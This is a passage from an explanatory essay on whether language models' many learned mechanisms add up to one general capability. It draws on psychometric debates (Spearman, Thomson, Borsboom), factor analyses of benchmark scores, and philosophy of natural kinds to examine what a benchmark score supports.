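The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the explanations. But the most complete explanations are for the narrowest tasks. For arithmetic and number naming, the researchers could estimate how much of the behaviour they had reproduced. For learning from examples, the broadest capability in the table, the main evidence is that performance drops without certain heads.

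An explanation that works for single steps may also fall short on longer problems. If a circuit reproduced a model's choice at each step of reasoning 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a whole chain of 100 steps only about 37 per cent of the time.

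## Why can models be ranked on one scale if they contain many mechanisms?

People rank whole language models with a single number, even though arithmetic alone may take thousands of specialised neurons. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is more than one way for thousands of separate mechanisms to produce scores that vary along a single dimension, so such a scale doesn't have to reflect a single mechanism.

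### When every model learns in the same order

If QH2 is exactly true, the number of quanta a network has learned, n, determines which quanta it has and therefore how it scores on every possible test. In this example, three models learn five skills in the order of the columns. The last three columns give their percentage scores on tests that weight the skills differently.

| Model | Copying | Past tenses | Capital cities | Addition | Rhyming | All skills count equally | Copying counts for 60%, the others for 10% each | Addition counts for 60%, the others for 10% each |
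|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ✓ | | | | | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Medium | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Large | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 80 | 90 | 90 |

Pass/fail results that form a staircase like this are called a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who developed the idea in the 1940s for surveys of people's attitudes. If you know how many items a model passed, you also know which ones. For example, a model with three skills must have copying, past tenses and capital cities.

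Changing the weights changes the gaps between models. Large leads Medium by 20 points on the first test, 10 on the second and 60 on the third. But no choice of weights can put Medium ahead, because Large has every skill that Medium has. The most it can do is make them tie, which happens if the test ignores addition. So the order of the models is meaningful, but the relative size of the gaps is not. The step from Small to Medium is bigger than the step from Medium to Large on the first test, but smaller on the third.

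The order can reverse if a model departs from the common sequence. If Large had learned rhyming instead of capital cities, it would still have four skills and score 80 on the first test. But it would score 40, and Medium 80, on a test in which capital cities counted for 60 per cent and each other skill for 10 per cent.

A ranking is stable if the stronger model does at least as well as the weaker one on every skill, even when skills can be partly learned. Real language models learn small tasks in similar but not identical orders, so one scale should work well for broad tests but sometimes fail for narrow ones.

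### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's bonds

Psychologists have debated the same question about people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. He proposed that each score combines a general factor, g, which affects all tests, with a factor specific to that test. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance between people's scores on intelligence tests.

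In Spearman's theory, if g is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with g. The theory therefore predicts that r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃ for any four tests, where r₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3, and so on. Spearman checked for this equality in his data and took it as a sign of a general factor.

Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 with dice experiments. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), they were meant to show that overlapping causes could produce Spearman's pattern without a general factor. In the later version of Thomson's theory, the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them. The expected correlation between two tests can be derived in four steps.

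1. There are N bonds. Each varies from person to person, independently of the others and with the same variance, v.
2. Test 1 uses a fraction p₁ of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of what those bonds contribute. The variance of the scores is therefore v × p₁N. For test 2 it is v × p₂N.
3. Because each test samples at random, the two have about p₁p₂N bonds in common. Only these make the scores vary together, so the covariance is v × p₁p₂N.
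4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. N and v cancel, which leaves √(p₁p₂).

If the tests use fractions of 0.4 and 0.6 of 1,000 bonds, they use 400 and 600 bonds and share about 240. The correlation is 240/√(400 × 600), or about 0.49, although no bond is connected to another. These correlations also satisfy Spearman's equation, since both sides equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄).

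The two theories fit the same data equally well, and Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) showed in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* that they cannot be distinguished statistically. Yet according to *Measuring mental capacity*, they imply "radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

Tredoux objects that the bond model restates g instead of replacing it. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of bonds a test uses, p, is its dependence on g. The mathematics supports him, because a test's correlation with the total of all the bonds is √p, which Spearman would call its correlation with g. But a thousand small general parts still differ from a single large one, because damage to one bond would hardly affect any score, whereas damage to a single source of g would lower them all.

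Two later theories also assume no single general mechanism. According to mutualism, abilities that start out separate become correlated because they help one another grow, as reading helps a child learn history. Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory, a newer version of Thomson's idea, in 2016. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that it combines general executive processes with more specialised ones. Both theories have rough counterparts in neural networks, where learning one skill can speed up learning another, and function-vector heads serve many kinds of task.

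### Tests with nothing in common

Bonds resemble quanta, but in Thomson's model two tests with no bonds in common have a correlation of zero, whereas a common learning order makes tests correlate even if they share no quanta. In the three-model example, copying, capital cities and rhyming could form one test, and past tenses and addition another. Small, Medium and Large would pass 1, 2 and 2 items on the first test and 0, 1 and 2 on the second, a correlation of 0.87.

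The tests correlate because some models have learned more than others. In Thomson's model, people differ much less in how many bonds they have. If each person had an even chance of having each of 1,000 independent bonds, about 95 per cent of people would have between 468 and 532. Language models range from those that have learned very little to those that have learned a great deal.

Scores on broad tests can correlate even if networks learn skills in no common order, because some networks learn more skills than others. Suppose each network learns its own random selection of skills, and the fraction it learns is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Scores on two tests of 100 skills each, with no skill in common, would then have a correlation of about 0.98. For two tests of a single skill each, the correlation would be only 0.33. A common order therefore matters most for narrow tests,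 and for whether a ranking stays the same when the scoring weights change.

Statistically removing the effect of the total amount learned would not tell these explanations apart. In Thomson's model, that total plays the part of g, so on average removing its effect makes the correlations disappear there too. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If there are fewer factors than tests, the expected scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas a large number of bonds may impose no such limit. Random noise in the scores would make this difference harder to detect.

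Researchers can learn more by experimenting on networks.

- They can switch off parts of a network to find out which ones each test needs. If correlations rise and fall with the overlap between these parts, that favours Thomson. If tests with no overlap correlate just as strongly, differences in the amount learned are the better explanation.
- They can compare models skill by skill. With a common order, a weaker model's skills are a subset of a stronger model's, and two models with the same number of skills have the same ones.
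- They can train networks of various sizes on data in which the skills have different frequencies for each network. This should disrupt a common order, so results on narrow tests would agree less. In Thomson's model, the correlations depend only on which bonds the tests share, so they should stay the same.

If a single mechanism produced g, switching it off would lower scores on every test. Switching off a shared prerequisite, such as parsing the question, would do the same, so to identify a mechanism as the source of g, researchers would also have to show that improving it alone raises all the scores.

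### From 77 models to an index

Researchers usually use principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation in scores lies along one dimension. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. The benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. The second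 component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

Within each model family, the first component rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training, which explained over 90 per cent of its variation. Families differed in how much capability they gained from the same computation. We would expect this pattern if the first component mostly reflected how much a model had learned, whatever the mechanisms.

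Epoch AI's index is explicitly based on a single dimension. It gives each model a position on the scale and each benchmark an S-shaped curve that converts this position into an expected score. This is a looser version of a Guttman scale, since a model with a higher index should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks, so the index can compare models that were tested on different ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

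Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the underlying scores to see what the index misses. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests of agents, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

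Models that differ on this component can swap ranks when the test changes, as Medium and Large did when Large lacked the mechanism for capital cities. The component may be small because few of the benchmarks measure what it reflects, so we can't judge from its size how much it matters to someone who needs a model for agentic tasks or math. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models, which could have affected both components.

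Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but the abilities improve together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics. A third possibility, based on the quantization model, is that training on ordinary text improves thousands of skills at once, without a single underlying ability or separate work on each skill.

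### Factor analyses from 2026

Several researchers have since found an even larger first dimension. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, while *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used 19 kinds of puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on subjects such as logic, sarcasm and geometric shapes.

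| Source | Models with complete data | Tests | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the factors share |

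The last figure comes from a factor analysis with five factors. Factor analysis excludes variation specific to each test, so its percentages are not directly comparable with shares of total variance.

Chance can't explain shares this large. In random data of the same shape as Zhu's, the first component would exceed about 15 per cent of the variance only one time in twenty. Thomson's overlap is also unlikely to explain them by itself. The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. If every benchmark used the same fraction p of the bonds, the expected correlation would be √(p × p) = p, so each benchmark would have to use 79 per cent of them. That seems implausibly high for benchmarks as different as instruction following and scientific coding.

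Overlap seems to play some part. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Correlations between the puzzles Kearns analysed varied more. The correlation was 0.93 between two puzzles that involve recalling attributes from a list, but only 0.11 between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying. However, both puzzles in the second pair have only two possible answers, so lucky guesses add noise that lowers their correlation.

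*AGC-Bench* reports that its creativity factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on letter-string analogies. They took this to mean that the factor was not just fluid reasoning. But one kind of puzzle captures only part of what makes some models better than others, so the remaining factor could still reflect how much each model has learned.

The size of the first factor also depends on how researchers express the scores. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation between ability and performance, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41 and 37 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns regarded the original factor as largely a proxy for model size, but the transformation alone produced this change, before he added size to the analysis. A similar transformation had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share of the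 common variance from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent.

A dominant dimension can still leave out useful information. Zhu predicted each model's score on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, using its scores on the other eleven benchmarks each time. The average of those scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better. Under the usual statistical rule, only one factor was strong enough to keep, so factors that fail the rule can still improve predictions.

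### What can inflate the correlations

Samples that mix old and new models can make unrelated abilities look connected. Suppose scores on two tests are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test. If half the models come from a year when the average on both tests was 40 and half from a year when it was 60, the correlation across all the models is 0.80. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks with few scores spread over a long period show higher correlations for this reason.

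In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but this drop was within the margin of error. When Kearns controlled for parameter count instead, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

We can't treat the remaining correlation as evidence of a single general mechanism. Parameter count and release date are imperfect measures of how much a model has learned, which also depends on its data and training. Two models of the same size could have learned very different numbers of quanta, and this would make scores correlate even across tests that share no quanta.

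If differences in the amount learned cause most of the correlation, the correlation should weaken among models that have learned similar amounts. Krakauer's figures seem to show this. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from 2023 to early 2024, but only 64 per cent among those from late 2024 onwards. However, the groups were small, with eight models in the earlier one and four in the later one. With four models, at most three components can have any variance, so the first component must account for at least a third of the total whatever the scores are. Krakauer calls these results provisional. He suggests that models which reason at length had begun to specialise, which would also weaken the correlation.

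Counting closely related models separately makes a sample look larger than it is. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models with only 64 distinct architectures. Zhu's 96 entries included the same model at different reasoning settings. Keeping one entry per model left 89, and the first factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent. Near-copies can therefore make a dominant factor look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on where their scores fall in the range.

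Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, which could make models' scores correlate without any shared mechanism. In the quantization model, this overlap is part of why scores correlate, because the text determines how often each skill is useful and so helps set the shared order in which models learn skills. A ranking based on that order should hold for models trained on similar text, but it may not apply to learners with a different history.

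*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the data. It notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It therefore uses four scales instead of one.

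## Is a capability made of many mechanisms still one thing?

Models can be ranked on one scale simply because some have learned more than others, even if thousands of separate mechanisms produce their answers. It is less clear whether a term like "reasoning ability" refers to anything beyond the list of things a model can do.

1. A construct is vindicated only if one mechanism explains most of the behaviour that the construct is meant to explain.
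2. In broad capabilities such as reasoning, no single mechanism explains most of the behaviour.
3. Therefore, constructs such as reasoning ability are not vindicated.

Vindicating a construct here means showing that it refers to something real that people can use to explain what a model does and predict the model's performance on new tasks. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the construct has to reject one of the premises.

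### Most of what?

If the quantization model is right, Premise 2 seems true, because the most useful quantum accounts for well under half of what there is to learn from text. But "most of the behaviour" can mean several things.

A mechanism could explain "most" of a behaviour in the sense that a model without the mechanism would lose most of that behaviour. On the quiz in which every question needs the same parsing step and a different fact, a model without the parsing step scores zero. By this standard premise 2 is probably false, because many broad capabilities will have some step that nearly every problem needs. A capability may have several such steps, and then each of them explains "most" of the behaviour.

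It could also mean the difference between models. If two models share the parsing step but know different numbers of facts, parsing explains none of the gap between their scores. People usually cite reasoning ability to explain this kind of gap, such as when a new model does better than an old one. Premise 2 is most plausible on this reading, although nobody has measured the shares for reasoning.

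Researchers can also describe addition as one mechanism, as two, or as thousands of rules, depending on how finely they divide up the network. If premise 1 were true, whether addition is a real ability would depend on which description they chose, which is a reason to doubt the premise.

Even if one mechanism explained most of a model's test score, that would not be enough to validate the construct the test is meant to measure. If a model had memorised the answers to a reasoning test, one look-up mechanism might explain nearly all of its score, but we would learn nothing about its reasoning from that score. What else the mechanism can do matters as much as how much of the score it explains.

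### Height has thousands of causes

Genetics is a counterexample to premise 1. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* describes an early twentieth-century dispute between geneticists who studied traits that depend on one gene and statisticians who pointed out that traits like height vary continuously. R. A. Fisher resolved it in 1918 by showing that many genes with small effects can together produce continuous variation.

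The effects turned out to be very small. An analysis of more than 700,000 people found over 3,290 places in the genome where differences in DNA go with differences in height. According to *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine*, together they may account for only 24 per cent of the variation in height, or about 0.007 per cent each on average. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* adds that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters in the genome seem to contribute.

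Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model as an explanation in 2017. As *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* describes it, a trait has a limited number of core genes with a known biological role in it. The other genes active in the relevant cells outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more. Because genes regulate one another in dense networks, nearly all of these other genes affect the trait slightly, and their combined effect can far exceed that of the core genes.

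Height is real even though no single gene explains most of its variation, so premise 1 is false as a general rule.

We can measure height without knowing its causes, and a different tape measure won't change who is taller. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden point out that height rests on a physical operation, laying lengths end to end. Two one-metre rods placed in a line match a two-metre rod. Reasoning has no such operation, since solving two easy problems does not amount to solving one that is twice as hard. Researchers can observe reasoning ability only through tests, and the results depend on the skills whose unity is in question. A different test can put the models in a different order.

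This reply defeats the argument that reasoning must be real because height is. But it doesn't support premise 1, because the difference it identifies between height and reasoning is in how we measure them, not in how many mechanisms each involves.

Other traits confirm that the number of causes is a poor guide to whether something is one thing. Urate is one thing by any standard, a single chemical that a laboratory can measure, but *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that its level depends on a huge number of genetic variants. Diabetes also depends on a huge number of variants, but it is closer to a composite because it reflects several distinct processes, including how the body handles fats and how well its insulin-producing cells work.

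Changing a mechanism can have a large effect even if that mechanism explains little of the existing variation. *Challenges in understanding common disease* points out that statins are very effective at lowering blood fats and the risk of heart disease, although the variation in both between people is spread over many genes. Similarly, one change to a network might greatly improve its reasoning even if no single mechanism explains why existing models differ.

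### A common cause need not be a mechanism

Many psychologists treat ability as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains why scores on different tests are correlated. Borsboom and colleagues argue that this practice makes sense only if the quantity is real. If a test ranks John above Jane, the ranking can be mistaken only if there is a true order. If intelligence were just the test score, no score could be wrong. Every test would also define its own kind of intelligence, so the first two questions of a three-question test would measure something different from the last two.

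On this realist view, the latent variable causes the scores only in the sense that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores. Borsboom and colleagues deny that the usual statistical models show intelligence at work inside any one person. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, recalls what addition is, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This process involves perception, memory and insight, but intelligence doesn't appear as a further step. Two equally intelligent people may miss the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets patterns and the other because he can't picture a rotated shape.

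So these realists have no use for premise 1. They expect that a single latent variable can emerge from many distinct processes.

For language models, an obvious candidate for the common cause is the amount of training together with the size of the network. More of either would raise scores on rhyming and capital cities as well as on logic puzzles. This cause could justify talking about general capability, but reasoning ability would need a separate cause that affects reasoning tests more than others.

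The philosopher Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) wrote that this objection made clear how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

Researchers can study this question more easily in networks than in people, because they can save snapshots of one network as it trains. If its scores on different tests rise together in the same pattern as scores vary across finished networks, a single dimension may describe both the changes within a network and the differences between networks. Borsboom and colleagues call such a construct locally homogeneous and expect it to be uncommon in psychology. Language models might come closer to local homogeneity than people do, because different models learn small tasks in a similar order.

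A good statistical fit across many AI models can't replace this kind of test. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which one person's scores depended on one latent variable, another's on two, and so on. A statistical model with one or two latent variables still fitted the differences between people very well. They also note that correlations can't distinguish five continuous personality factors from six types of person. By the same mathematics, a single factor of general capability produces the same correlations as two types of AI model, one strong and one weak.

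### Two ways to read one benchmark

Researchers can interpret a score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU in two ways. In a reflective model, an underlying level of knowledge causes the answers, and the score estimates that level. In a formative model, the score is a summary of the answers. The usual example of a formative measure is socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from it.

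| | Reflective reading of MMLU | Formative reading of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| What the score is | An estimate of a level of knowledge that exists apart from the exam | A summary of the answers |
| Effect of replacing the law questions with physics questions | The exam measures the same thing, perhaps more or less precisely | The exam measures something else |
| What it would mean for the score to be wrong | It differs from the model's true level | Someone added up the answers wrongly, or the sample of questions was unrepresentative |
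| How to justify the weight of each subject | By how strongly the answers depend on the underlying level | By what the score is for |

Researchers can test the reflective reading. If it is right, then among models with the same level of knowledge, answers in one subject should not help predict answers in another. Psychologists call this local independence. Suppose two models both average 60 per cent across 100 law questions and 100 physics questions of equal difficulty. Chance alone would typically move each subject score by about 5 points. If one model gets 80 per cent in law and 40 in physics, the other does the reverse, and both repeat the pattern on new questions, a single level of knowledge can't explain their scores.

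Principal component analysis does not establish the reflective reading, in which one underlying capability causes the scores, even when the first component accounts for most of the variance. The first component is a weighted sum of the scores, so it is a formative measure by construction.

The two readings are easy to confuse in the quantization model. If all networks learned quanta in exactly the same order, the number of quanta a network had learned would pass the test of local independence perfectly. But that number is only a count of what the network has learned, and it doesn't cause the network's skills.

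### Skills that hold together

Another kind of realist looks for an organised set of mechanisms instead of a common cause. This view comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, the categories that mark real divisions in nature. As Taylor (2018) explains in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, Boyd requires the members of a kind to share many scientifically useful properties, though not every member has all of them. A causal mechanism must also explain why the properties occur together, so that finding some of them in a new case is a reason to expect the others.

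Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, adapted this idea to disorders that have no single cause. They propose that a disorder's features come from networks of mechanisms that act on and reinforce one another. On this view, a disorder has typical and marginal members, as a species does. *The autism puzzle*, which challenges their proposal, explains that the members of such a kind need not share any fixed set of characteristics. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) defends a similar view of diseases in general, in which the underlying mechanism explains why certain symptoms, responses to treatment and prognoses occur together.

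Reasoning could be one capability even if no single mechanism produces it. Its skills might be linked because many of them share prerequisites, because learning one makes others easier to learn, or because ordinary text gives practice in all of them. Researchers could test this by removing one kind of reasoning, such as geometric proofs, from the training data. If the network also became worse at other kinds of reasoning, and more so than at rhyming, that would suggest the skills support one another. If it became worse only at proofs, "reasoning" would be a label for separate skills.

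It is harder to say how similar the skills and their mechanisms have to be. Taylor describes a dispute over whether concepts form a natural kind. Daniel Weiskopf argues that they do, partly because all concepts can combine with others, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon". Edouard Machery replies that different sorts of concept play different roles when they combine. Both accept that concepts combine, but Machery wants the similarity to hold at a finer level of detail. The same difficulty arises with a proof and a travel plan, which both involve keeping track of several conditions at once, though a network might do this differently for each.

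Taylor suggests examining how scientists use a category to predict and explain, and concludes that for concepts and emotions there is no definite answer. One practical way to apply this approach to reasoning would be to predict a model's score on a new reasoning test twice, first from its average on other reasoning tests and then from its average on tests of all kinds. If the first prediction is no more accurate than the second, the category of reasoning adds nothing to a general measure of capability, at least for this purpose.

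### A useful summary or a list of skills

An instrumentalist would be satisfied if a reasoning score predicted something people care about, whatever produced the score. Kendler and colleagues describe a similar attitude in psychiatry, whose diagnostic manuals define useful categories without requiring a shared cause. This attitude has had some success with language models, since a simple average of other scores predicted results on Zhu's work-like benchmarks well.

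Instrumentalists can also explain what is wrong with a score that a model earned by memorising the answers. They can say that the score is a poor predictor of results on new problems, without having to say that it overstates the model's true ability.

Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalism doesn't explain why the predictions work and gives no principled way to weight the questions. The objection about weights is weaker if the purpose is clear, because researchers can choose the weights that best predict the outcome they care about. The missing explanation is a bigger problem, because someone who doesn't know why an average predicts performance at work can't tell whether it will still do so for models trained in a new way.

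Eliminativists would drop the construct. Taylor quotes Paul Griffiths, who wanted to eliminate "emotion" from the vocabulary of psychology, and Machery, who wanted to do the same with "concept" and keep narrower categories. Suspicion of the word "ability" is older. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) opens with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's warning that once you have made the noun "ability" out of the adjective "able", "you are in trouble". For example, "The model solved the puzzle because of its reasoning ability" may mean little more than that the model was able to solve the puzzle.

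An eliminativist would replace a broad ability with a list of skills and report how well a model performs each one. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) recommends something close to this for practical reasons. It defines a capability as a detailed specification of how a model should behave, and measures how often the model fails to meet it. For a model that summarises contracts, the list might give separate failure rates for dates, negations and tables. A user learns more from these rates than from an overall accuracy of 94 per cent, because they show where the model fails.

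Such a list is useful, but it can't fully replace broader categories. If skills have a long tail, the list would never be complete. Testing even 2,400 skills with 100 questions each would take 240,000 questions, and problems that use several skills at once would not belong to any single entry. The argument meant to eliminate reasoning also applies to the list's entries. "Adding three-digit numbers" covers many small rules too, so someone who applied premise 1 consistently would have to eliminate addition and keep only the rules.

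### Understanding, one task at a time

Philosophers writing about language models have mostly asked about understanding rather than reasoning scores. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding by the internal structure a network has developed.

- A network has conceptual understanding if it has features that connect different descriptions of the same thing.
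- It has state-of-the-world understanding if it has learned factual connections between features, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- It has principled understanding if it has found a compact circuit that connects many facts, so that it no longer has to rely on having memorised them.

Their main example of the first kind is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it responds most strongly only when the bridge is the subject. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

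Premise 1 requires one mechanism behind many answers, and only principled understanding resembles that. Even there, Beckmann and Queloz say that simpler mechanisms, including memorised text and rules of thumb, still operate alongside the more sophisticated ones. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task rather than placing the whole model at one level. If a model used an exact method for small sums and rough rules for large ones, it could have principled understanding of only the small sums, although both are addition.

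Philosophical accounts of ability set a different standard, based more on success than on its internal causes. To have an ability, a model must succeed reliably over a suitable range of problems, under favourable conditions, and not by coincidence. A model that answers "B" to every question will get full marks on a quiz where every answer is B, but this doesn't show any knowledge of the subject. A model that solves a problem under one prompt and fails under another may still have the ability in both cases, just as a pianist can still play when there is no piano in the room. A collection of thousands of rules could meet this standard if together they covered the range of problems.

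This gives "the model can add" a clear meaning even if no one mechanism handles all addition. It also makes the claim incomplete until someone specifies the range of problems and the conditions.

### What a test score supports

For a broad capability, that range is a distribution of tasks, which describes how often each kind of problem occurs. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of problems of a common kind and 20 per cent of problems of a rare kind. If 90 per cent of a test's questions are of the common kind, the model scores 87.5 per cent. In a job where half the problems are of the rare kind, it would succeed only 57.5 per cent of the time. Its abilities are the same in both settings, so a user can learn little from a score without knowing the mix of questions behind it.

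A random sample of ordinary problems will miss most rare skills. If one problem in 10,000 needs a certain skill, a test of 1,000 random problems has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 problems. Test developers can avoid this by deliberately writing questions for rare skills. If they also report the results for those skills separately, anyone can combine the results in the proportions that matter to them.

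A perfect score on common problems is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a model always fails on a class of problems that makes up 2 per cent of its work, and solves all the others. It still has a 13 per cent chance of solving all of 100 randomly chosen problems. If the developers drew the test only from common problems, a perfect score would provide no direct evidence about that class, however many problems the test included.

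How much anyone can infer beyond the tested tasks depends on what, if anything, holds the skills together.

| Position | What a high score on one reasoning test supports | What would undercut the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause realism | A high score on any other good test of reasoning | Stable differences in performance between models at the same estimated level |
| Cluster realism | Good performance on other skills that the same mechanisms or training hold together | Training that improves some of these skills without the others |
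| Instrumentalism | Success on outcomes that the score has predicted before | A new kind of model for which the prediction fails |
| Eliminativism | Good performance on the skills tested | Evidence that a listed skill itself splits into parts |

If the quantization model is right about the order of learning, a model that solves problems requiring a rare skill has probably learned the more common skills too, but success with common skills is only weak evidence of rare ones. In the strictest version, a model with 1,000 quanta and one with a million would both get full marks on a test that covers only the 500 most useful quanta. To tell them apart, the test would need questions that require quanta further along the sequence. Because real models do not all learn in the same order, developers would also need to test several skills at each level of rarity.
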